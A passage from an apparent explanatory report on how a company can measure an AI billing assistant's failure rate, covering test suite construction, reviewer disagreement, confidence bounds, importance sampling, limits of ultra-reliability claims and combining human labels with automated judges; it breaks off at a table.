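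Next, the company sorts the disputes by type and checks that it has enough of each. In the earlier example, cancelled contracts made up 5% of company A's disputes, so a random sample of 600 would include only about 30 of them. The company could instead collect 200 disputes of each of the three types if it then weights the results by each type's share of its disputes. With failure rates of 1%, 2% and 20%, the unweighted failure rate would be 7.7%, while company A's customers experience a rate of 2.2%.

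Reviewers use the failure rubric to decide whether a conversation failed. Zheng and colleagues score each case on 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, and acknowledge that equal weighting doesn't reflect how severe an error is. An assistant that met 29 criteria but failed the other by disclosing another customer's address would score 97%. The company's rubric therefore needs a rule that counts a conversation as a serious failure if it contains even one event of level 3 or above.

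It also helps to score experienced staff with the rubric before scoring the assistant. When physicians answered 285 of the Chinese cases, their answers met only 34% of the criteria, about 10 out of 30. A company that got a similar result would know that its rubric described an ideal answer rather than the minimum it required.

Expert labels are usually the main expense. Arnal and colleagues' graders needed about five hours to grade six models' answers to one question, and more than 4,000 hours for the whole suite. Billing transcripts are much shorter. If each takes six minutes to label, two reviewers could both label the same 600 transcripts in a combined 120 hours. A developer can afford far more labeling. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, though these reflect how people use ChatGPT.

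For at least part of the suite, two reviewers should label each case independently, so that the company can measure how much they disagree. The share of cases on which they agree is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose each reviewer marks 25 of 1,000 conversations as serious failures, but only 5 of these are the same conversations. They agree on 960 of the 1,000, or 96%, although each confirms only a fifth of the other's failures. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

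$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two reviewers who each marked 2.5% of conversations at random would agree 95.1% of the time. With observed agreement of 96%, kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Trained experts can agree almost as poorly. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), physicians looked for errors in the records of clinic visits. The researchers trained them by video call, held regular office hours and supplied an agreed example of every grade. Even so, the physicians' kappa for whether a record contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the kind of error. When the telephone company's reviewers disagree, a third reviewer can decide, but someone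 should also read the disputed cases as a group. Many may come from one gap in the rubric, such as not saying whether "your refund should arrive soon" counts as a false report that the dispute is settled.

The company should then keep part of the suite hidden, perhaps a third, because the people who write the assistant's instructions will adjust them to the cases they can see, and a developer that receives the cases might train on them. The hidden cases give a fair estimate of reliability only while nobody uses them to improve the assistant. If the team changes the instructions after every hidden test, the instructions will gradually fit those cases too.

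Finally, the company records version numbers for the cases, labels, rubric and service configuration, and rescores earlier results whenever someone corrects a label.

### Customer data and synthetic cases

Real disputes contain personal data. In the study by Korom and colleagues, names, dates of birth, telephone numbers, record numbers and specific locations were removed before the researchers saw any records. The clinics had already trained their staff to leave such details out of free-text notes, and a check found possible identifiers in only about 5 notes per 10,000. The telephone company would also have to preserve the details the task depends on. Nobody can judge a dispute about a duplicate charge without the dates and amounts, so shifting all the dates in an account by the same number of days would be better than deleting them.

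Requiring consent can change the mix of cases in a test suite. Korom and colleagues used only visits by patients who had agreed to research use of their data, 77.7% of the eligible visits. If customers with the most sensitive disputes refuse more often, the suite will have too few of those disputes.

Synthetic cases, which a person or a model invents, avoid most of these problems and can cover disputes too rare to appear in a three-month sample. But there is little direct evidence on whether the failure rate on synthetic cases predicts the rate on real ones. HealthBench shows that it is practical to build a large suite partly from synthetic conversations, but not that failure rates on those conversations predict failure rates in real use.

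A suite of invented cases could understate or overstate the failure rate. It may understate the rate because real customers often leave out context that someone inventing a case would include, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the prompt supplied less context. A suite written to defeat the model will probably overstate the rate.

The company can check this by running its own assistant on several hundred real and several hundred synthetic disputes about late fees, mixing the transcripts so that reviewers don't know which are which, and comparing the two failure rates. If the rates differ clearly, synthetic disputes are still useful for finding faults but shouldn't contribute to the estimate. Even if the rates match for late fees, they may not match for disputes about cancelled contracts.

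### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels make it hard to measure a very reliable assistant. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *a* the share of good conversations that reviewers wrongly mark as failures, and *m* the share of failures that they miss. Then

$$\text{recorded failure rate} = f(1-m) + (1-f)\,a$$

If both kinds of error occur 2% of the time, the results are as follows.

| True failure rate | Recorded failure rate | Share of recorded failures that are label errors |
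|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 80% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 67% |
| 5% | 6.8% | 28% |
| 20% | 21.2% | 8% |

The label errors hardly matter for an assistant that fails 20% of the time. But they make one that fails 1% of the time appear to fail 3% of the time, however many cases the telephone company tests, so the company would reject an assistant that easily meets its 2.5% requirement.

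If the company knew the error rates exactly, it could solve the equation for *f* and recover the 1%. But it has to estimate them, and small mistakes in the estimates change the result a lot. With a recorded rate of 2.96%, the corrected rate is 1.5% if the company estimates that reviewers err 1.5% of the time, and 0.5% if it estimates that they err 2.5% of the time.

Error rates of this size are realistic. *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, compares HealthBench Professional's criteria with clinical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in a guideline and 28 (2.8%) contradicted one. A language model did much of the checking, followed by manual inspection, so these counts also contain some errors.

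Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found such errors because a model outperformed the answer key. They gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail on several. The experts who had supplied the problems then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions to all but one of these. Astra's final answers matched the corrected solutions, so it was right on 49 of the 50 problems. If, for example, four wrong solutions had stayed in the key, its failure rate would have appeared to be 10% instead of 2%. Even the one remaining failure is debatable, because the problem, which no model solved, depends on a rather loose reading of the prompt.

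If the telephone company's reviewers record 30 failures in 1,000 conversations, a senior colleague can quickly remove most false alarms by rereading those 30. But rereading only the failures can't raise the recorded failure rate, so the colleague should also reread a random sample of the conversations that passed, where a confident wrong explanation of a late fee is most likely to be.

A flawed suite can also give misleading results for the best models for months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) examines SWE-Bench Pro, a programming suite on which leading models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Some tests required details that the instructions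 never mentioned, so correct solutions failed, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the suite. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

Knowing that 30% of the tasks are broken isn't enough to correct the score. A model that passes 80.3% of all the tasks could have passed every broken task and 72% of the valid ones, or about a third of the broken tasks and every valid one. Its failure rate on valid tasks could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 28%.

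### A clinical assistant in live use

Korom and colleagues measured what happened when clinicians used a general-purpose model in one deployment, in a collaboration between OpenAI and Penda Health. Penda runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o at several points in a visit. It then displays green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem the clinician must acknowledge, and leaves every decision to the clinician.

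In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

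A test suite could not have produced these error rates, because they depend on people as well as on the model. In the first month clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda's staff also watched clinicians at work and found that many simultaneous requests had slowed the tool so much that its advice came late, a problem that testing before launch had not revealed.

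Fewer errors in the records may not mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) then reported a randomised trial of the tool's effect on outcomes, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The trial found better clinical notes with the tool but no clear effect on treatment failure. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

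The trial also comes close to estimating reliability for one use. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This figure doesn't count problems the tool missed. In the earlier study, physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of the visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green. The 4.2% also applies only to Penda's patients, Penda's instructions and one release of GPT-4o.

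The telephone company could copy the method that Penda used for its comparison group. Before launch, the billing assistant would draft replies to real disputes while staff answered the customers, and reviewers would label the drafts. This would test the assistant on the company's own requests, documents and tools without putting customers at risk. The drafts couldn't show how customers would respond to the assistant's replies, or how many would give up halfway through, so the company would still need to label a sample of live conversations after launch.

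## How many test cases a claim needs

Once the telephone company has built a suite from its own disputes, it has to decide how many conversations to run and label. Suppose it tests *n* conversations, reviewers find *k* serious failures, and the conversations are independent, so a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. The natural estimate of the failure rate is *k*/*n*, but the claim depends on the upper confidence bound. With a reliable assistant, *k* is often 0, 1 or 2, and the most common method for calculating this bound works badly for numbers that small.

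### Four ways to calculate the bound

The most common way is the *normal approximation*. In a large sample, the observed share of failures varies around the true rate *p* roughly in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The tester doesn't know *p* and uses the observed share, *p̂* = *k*/*n*, in its place:

$$\text{upper bound} = \hat p + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

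The formula uses 1.645 because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. If the test produces no failures, *p̂* and the square root are both 0, so the company would get an upper bound of exactly zero whether it tested 5 conversations or 5,000.

The *Wilson* interval avoids this by using the spread that each possible true rate would itself produce. It keeps every *p* for which the observed share lies within *z* = 1.645 standard deviations of *p*. This condition is a quadratic equation in *p*, and its larger solution is the bound:

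$$\text{upper bound} = \frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} + z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The *Clopper-Pearson* interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper bound is the rate *p* at which a test of this size would produce *k* or fewer failures only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

This bound keeps to the 5% error limit whatever the true rate is, but it is usually a little higher than necessary.

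The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes the tester's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. If the tester considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the updated distribution after the test is a *Beta* distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, and the bound is its 95th percentile. A tester could start from a more favourable prior based on other tasks, but would have to justify it.

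These are the 95% upper bounds from 200 conversations:

| Method | No failures | Two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 2.16% |
| Wilson | 1.33% | 2.98% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.49% | 3.11% |
| Beta, all rates equally likely | 1.48% | 3.10% |

After two failures, the company would launch if it used the normal approximation and wait if it used any of the others.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how much this matters. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sample sizes, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 cases, normal intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals,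 which are computed by resampling the observed cases to imitate sampling variation, also fell short. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the stated level even in small samples, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The 92.5% is an average over good and bad systems, and the normal approximation does much worse for very reliable ones. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 cases has no failures 37% of the time. Each of those tests gives an interval of zero width that misses the true rate, so the method's coverage can't exceed 63%.

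Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval over Clopper-Pearson. Their advice makes sense for error bars on a benchmark, but an acceptance test has to limit the risk of approving a bad system. With the Wilson bound, the company could accept the assistant after 106 conversations without a failure. An assistant that failed in exactly 2.5% of conversations would pass that test 6.8% of the time, which is above the claim's 5% limit. The sample sizes below therefore use Clopper-Pearson, the safer choice here.

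The Beta method is convenient for comparing two models. Suppose one fails in 2 of 200 conversations and the other in 6 of a different 200. The second failed three times as often, but the probability that its true failure rate is higher is only about 91%. If the company runs both models on the same disputes, it should compare them dispute by dispute, because some disputes are hard for both models and a paired comparison removes much of that shared variation.

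### Tests without a failure

When *k* is 0, the left side of the Clopper-Pearson equation is just (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of *n* conversations without a failure. To support a claim that the rate is below *p*, the company needs enough conversations to make this probability 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate of 2.5%, the exact formula gives 118.3, so the company needs 119 conversations without a serious failure. At 99% confidence it would need 182. If it allows one or two failures, the Clopper-Pearson equation gives larger numbers:

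| Claim, with 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 2.5% | 119 | 188 | 250 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Failure rate below 0.001% | 299,572 | 474,385 | 629,578 |

At six minutes per transcript, one reviewer can label 119 conversations in about 12 hours. Labeling enough conversations to support the 0.1% claim would take about 300 hours, and the 0.001% claim would require about 30,000 hours, which is more than 15 years of full-time work.

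The smallest test may not be the best one, because a good assistant can easily fail it. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, well within the requirement, has only a 30% chance of completing 119 conversations without a failure. A test of 250 conversations that allows two failures would pass this assistant 54% of the time. To raise that to about 80%, the company would need a test of roughly 470 conversations that allows six failures.

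The company has to choose the size of the test before testing starts. Suppose it plans for 119 conversations, sees one failure, and then adds 69 more to reach the 188 in the next column. An assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 2.5% now has two chances to pass and does so 7.5% of the time.

In Zhao's illustrative case, the estimated failure rate was 1.8% and the upper bound was 2.9%. By the same calculations, twelve failures in 670 independent conversations would give about those figures. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, a total of about 1,400 conversations would resolve the case by bringing the upper bound below 2.5%.

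### Conversations that share a customer

Conversations with the same customer are often not independent. If the assistant misreads an unusual contract once, it will probably misread it again when the same customer returns. Let *m* be the number of conversations per customer and *ρ* the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same customer. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent conversations that would estimate the average equally well, is

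$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the company tests 200 conversations, five from each of 40 customers, and the correlation is 0.3. The denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 conversations provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound is therefore 3.2%, which is too high for the claim, rather than the 1.5% that 200 independent conversations would give.

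The company could reach an effective sample size of 119 with five conversations from each of 53 customers, or one from each of 119. Thousands of extra transcripts from the same 40 customers would bring it only slightly above 119, because the effective size approaches 40/0.3, or about 133, as *m* grows.

The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide to a bound based on zero or one failure. The company also needs to know *ρ*, which it can't estimate from a test with almost no failures. A standard correction, *clustered standard errors*, adds the covariance between results from the same group to the normal approximation. But with no failures, every estimated covariance is zero, so the interval still has zero width.

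In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on clustered standard errors did not have their stated coverage in small samples. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate did. The comparison favoured that model, because the simulated data were generated the way the model assumes. The telephone company can avoid most of the problem more simply by drawing one conversation per customer.

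Besides a shared customer, Zhao lists shared incidents, snapshots of retrieved documents and computing conditions as links between conversations. If someone enters the wrong late fee in the policy documents on the day of the test, every late-fee dispute may fail for the same reason. The company should therefore record the customer, date, incident and document version for each conversation, so it can identify linked conversations afterwards.

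### Running the same case again

Since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, a tester may be tempted to run each case several times and count every run. Let *B* be the variance in failure probability between cases, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same case. With *n* cases and *m* runs of each,

$$\text{variance of the estimated failure rate} = \frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nm}$$

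Extra runs reduce only the second term, while new cases reduce both. Suppose the company runs 200 disputes five times each. If every dispute has the same 2% chance of failing on each run, *B* is zero and the 1,000 transcripts give as precise an estimate as running 1,000 different disputes once each. If instead four disputes always fail and the rest never do, *W* is zero and the extra 800 transcripts don't make the estimate any more precise.

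For a fixed number of transcripts, then, new disputes are never worse than repeated runs of the same disputes for estimating the failure rate, and are usually better. Repeated runs make sense when new disputes are scarce or expensive to write and extra runs are cheap to produce and score. Repeated runs also show whether a failure is persistent, which the company needs to know if it wants to send certain kinds of dispute to staff.

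Repeated runs can also help measure a model's score on a fixed set of tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of runs between new tasks and repeats. It uses recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where each of 16 model configurations attempted 880 tasks five times. A configuration's full score is the average over all 4,400 of its runs, and the tester is limited to 1,100.

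Their method runs every task once, then runs 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. One run per task can give exactly the right score, but the tester can't tell, because the four unseen runs of each task might have gone differently. If the first and second runs of the repeated tasks rarely disagree, the unseen runs probably agree too, and the method can justify a narrower interval.

In 15 of 16 configurations, the method gave narrower 95% intervals on average than drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. An interval 4 percentage points wide required a median of 1,100 runs with the method and 1,760 with random sampling. For longer tasks, in which each run consisted of up to two attempts by an agent, the method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

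These intervals describe the score on the 880 tasks, but the telephone company wants to know about disputes that customers haven't raised yet. Suppose 16 of the 880 disputes failed on every run and the others never failed. Repeated runs could measure the suite's 1.8% failure rate almost exactly. But the 880 disputes are a sample, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for new disputes would still be 2.7%, and only testing more disputes could lower it.

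### Concentrating tests where failures occur

For failure rates far below 0.1%, ordinary sampling wastes nearly all its effort on cases that succeed. *Importance sampling* applies the weighting already described for kinds of dispute to individual inputs, so that testers can run failure-prone ones far more often. If input *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in use and *Q*(*x*) in the test, a failure on it counts with weight *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). Adding up these weights over all the failures and dividing by the number of tests, *N*, gives

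$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failures } x}\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose one dispute in 1,000 involves a bill in two currencies, and the assistant fails on 10% of these and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%. A random sample of 1,000 disputes would include about one such bill and probably no failures. If the company makes half of its 1,000 test disputes two-currency bills, it will see about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the share of these bills in real use divided by their share in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.01%, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate, and random sampling would need over 500,000 disputes to match it.

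The company can do this only if it knows where the failures are. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use the *cross-entropy method* to find out. (Five nines means 99.999% success.) They start from templates for school mathematics problems in which names, objects and numbers can vary, such as a question about teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio. The method then works as follows:

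1. Give every value of every variable the same probability in *Q*.
2. Draw a batch of problems from *Q*, run the model and check the answers.
3. Among the failures, calculate how often each value occurs, weighting each failure by *P*/*Q* to correct for the way the batch was drawn.
4. Move *Q* a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. If there were no failures, leave *Q* as it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds.
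6. Mix *Q* with the original distribution *P*, which supplies 10% to 50% of the final draws. This ensures that every problem can still appear and that no weight becomes extremely large.
7. Estimate the failure rate from the weighted results, with a confidence interval.

The method works well if failures cluster around a few values, and in these experiments they often did. Kim and colleagues tested three small models on nine templates with about 100,000 problems each. They counted a failure when the majority vote of several answers was wrong. In one template, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the ratio had one cup of water, because the model needlessly converted between cups and teaspoons. In another, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. It repeatedly calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

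The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with votes over 16 answers. With votes over four answers, there was almost no saving for the same model and template. The largest saving for either of the other models was a factor of 17, and many were between one and five. The published factors also come from the most efficient combinations of batch size and final sample size, which a tester wouldn't know in advance.

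Two models that both exceeded 99.9% accuracy on a template still differed 2.4-fold in their estimated failure rates, with 254 failures per million problems for gpt-oss-20b and 614 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For each model, a conventional test of 1,000 problems would more likely than not find no failures.

The telephone company can't apply the method directly to its customers' messages. To calculate the weights, it must know how likely each test input is in real use and be able to generate inputs with chosen features. A template makes both possible, but no list of variables covers everything a customer might write. The method also requires a verdict on every test. Ten rounds of 500 problems, the smallest batch size Kim and colleagues used, require 5,000 verdicts. For a mathematics template, a formula supplies the correct answers automatically. But reviewers would need 500 hours to judge 5,000 billing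 conversations, and an automated judge makes errors, which may be more common than the failures being measured.

Part of the billing task could fit a template. The company could vary the tariff, payment date, discounts and fee, and let its billing system calculate the correct amount. This would measure how often the assistant gets the amount wrong, but not how often it misunderstands a vague complaint or falsely reports that a dispute is settled. The assistant also gives each customer a single answer, and Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective without majority votes, because random errors then obscure persistent ones.

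Concentrating the tests on one weakness can also mean missing a second. Suppose *Q* has concentrated on two-currency bills, only 10,000 of the 100,000 final tests come from ordinary use, and none of those 10,000 reveals another kind of failure. They may be the only tests that could have revealed one. By the zero-failure rule, an undiscovered kind of failure could then still have a rate of up to about 0.03%, even if the interval around the estimate is far narrower.

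### Reliability beyond what tests can show

Engineers had a similar debate about software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that a system's probability of failure during a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

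Some engineers hoped to avoid this by extrapolating from how a program improves as they repair it. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% during repairs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

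Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If a tester begins with no opinion about the failure rate and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. To expect a billion hours without a failure, the tester would need to have seen a billion already. Similarly, if the company starts out considering every failure rate equally likely and then sees 119 conversations without a failure, the probability that the next 119 will also have none is 120/239, or about 50%.

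A tester can claim more after a short test only if the tester already believed strongly that the system was reliable. In an example by Littlewood and Strigini, a tester who is prepared to run a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants to expect a million hours without failure, must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. They doubted that a good development process could justify such a belief. Even if a method has produced five successful systems out of five, a tester with no prior opinion of the method should give the sixth a 6/7 probability of success, or about 86%.

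Combining several systems and assuming that they fail independently doesn't help much either. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of disputes, and a dispute goes wrong only if both fail. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on one in 10,000 disputes. But if all the failures come from the hardest tenth of disputes, where each model fails 10% of the time, both fail on 1% of that tenth, or one in 1,000 disputes overall. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

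Later work on safety-critical software takes the same position. Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that tests can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for systems such as avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 includes a similar warning about using tests to demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

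None of this prevents a billing assistant from meeting a 2.5% requirement, which is millions of times less strict. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than they run in real use. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion level would take 1.3 years. Chatbots partly fit this exception, since a developer can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. This is the main obstacle for a billing assistant, so a claim of 99.999% reliability is realistic only for failures that a program can detect almost without error.

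Very reliable systems exist, and the evidence of their reliability comes from long use of many copies. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A popular model can build up a record of use much faster than a telephone switch, but a wrong explanation of a bill is harder to notice than a switch that has stopped working, and may go unnoticed.

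### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that the model will respond to it in a particular bad way. A prompt that produces only safe answers in a small test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous one. Developers can often calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to successive words, even if the bad answer never appears in the test.

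Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the riskiest prompt in a large deployment will be. They test 100 to 1,000 prompts, convert each prompt's probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. To make the forecast, they fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to a larger number of prompts.

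Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The straight line predicts a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who had seen only safe answers to the first 1,000 prompts could therefore still expect bad answers after launch.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using test sets of up to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could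 lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, which a deployer would have to check. The line is based on only ten scores, so a different test set can change the forecast considerably. The developer must also specify the bad behaviour precisely enough to calculate its probability. That might be possible for a false statement that a refund has been paid, but it is much harder for all the ways a model could explain a bill wrongly.

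An error of a factor of ten is acceptable for a warning. If the forecast for false refund statements rises steeply with the number of conversations, the developer has good reason to investigate before launch. But that error is far too large for an acceptance decision. With a forecast failure rate of 1%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and the telephone company's limit is 2.5%.

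## Combining a few human labels with many automated judgements

At six minutes per transcript, a reviewer needs 15 hours to label 150 conversations, while an automated judge can score thousands cheaply. If the telephone company skipped the reviewers and reported the judge's failure rate, any bias in the judge would distort that rate, however many conversations it scored.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that automated judgements can mislead when used alone, even in machine translation, a field with large collections of human ratings. The paper compared translation systems using GEMBA, a judge built on a language model. GEMBA's 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. *Prediction-powered inference*, which combines many automated scores with a few human ones, gave intervals that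 contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. These intervals were still narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

### Subtracting the judge's bias

To use the method, the company averages the judge's verdicts over many conversations. It then measures the judge's bias on a smaller set that reviewers have also labelled, and subtracts that bias. Let *H* be 1 if the reviewers mark a conversation as a failure and 0 if they don't, and let *J* be the same for the judge. With *n* labelled conversations and *N* others, and a bar for an average,

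$$\text{estimate} = \bar J_N - (\bar J_n - \bar H_n)$$

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Both sets are random samples of the same kind of conversation, so the two averages of *J* are equal in expectation and cancel. That leaves the expected value of *H*, which is the failure rate by the reviewers' standard. For example, a judge that flagged every conversation would average 1 in both sets, and the estimate would equal the failure rate the reviewers found. If the reviewers make systematic errors, the method reproduces them.

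The precision of the estimate does depend on the judge. The two sets are separate samples, so their variances add:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H-J)}{n}$$

The first term is small when the judge scores thousands of conversations. In the second, *H* − *J* is zero whenever the judge and the reviewers agree, so Var(*H* − *J*) is roughly the share of conversations on which they disagree. The labels alone would give a variance of Var(*H*)/*n*, and for a fairly reliable assistant Var(*H*) is roughly the failure rate. The judge therefore helps only if it disagrees with the reviewers less often than the assistant fails. If the assistant fails in 3% of conversations and the judge disagrees with the reviewers in 5%, the company would get a better estimate from the labels alone.

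A later version, *PPI++*, deals with this by giving the judge's scores a weight, *λ*:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar H_n + \lambda\,(\bar J_N - \bar J_n)$$

A weight of 0 gives the reviewers' failure rate and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The formula starts from the reviewers' rate and adjusts it for an unlucky draw. If the judge flags fewer of the labelled conversations than of the others, the labelled ones were probably a little easier than average, so the estimate goes up. Its variance is

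$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,J) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(J)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(J)}{N}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *λ* to zero gives the best weight, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance. Here *ρ* is the correlation between *H* and *J*:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H,J)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(J)} \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

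When *N* is much larger than *n*, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of about *ρ*². Gao and colleagues rank automatic metrics by this share. Because the correlation *ρ* is squared, a judge whose scores are negatively correlated with the human labels can also reduce the number needed.

The name prediction-powered inference dates from a 2023 article in *Science*, but survey statisticians already knew the method. As Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *No Free Lunch*, the original version is the *difference estimator* of survey sampling, and PPI++ is the *generalised regression estimator*, which dates from the 1970s. A survey might interview a few hundred households and adjust the results with tax records that exist for every household. Here, the human labels correspond to the interviews and the judge's scores to the tax records.

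### 150 labels and 3,000 judged conversations

Suppose the company wants to know how often the assistant fails in any way, serious or not. It labels 150 conversations and also runs the judge on them, with these invented results:

| | Judge: failure | Judge: no failure | Total |
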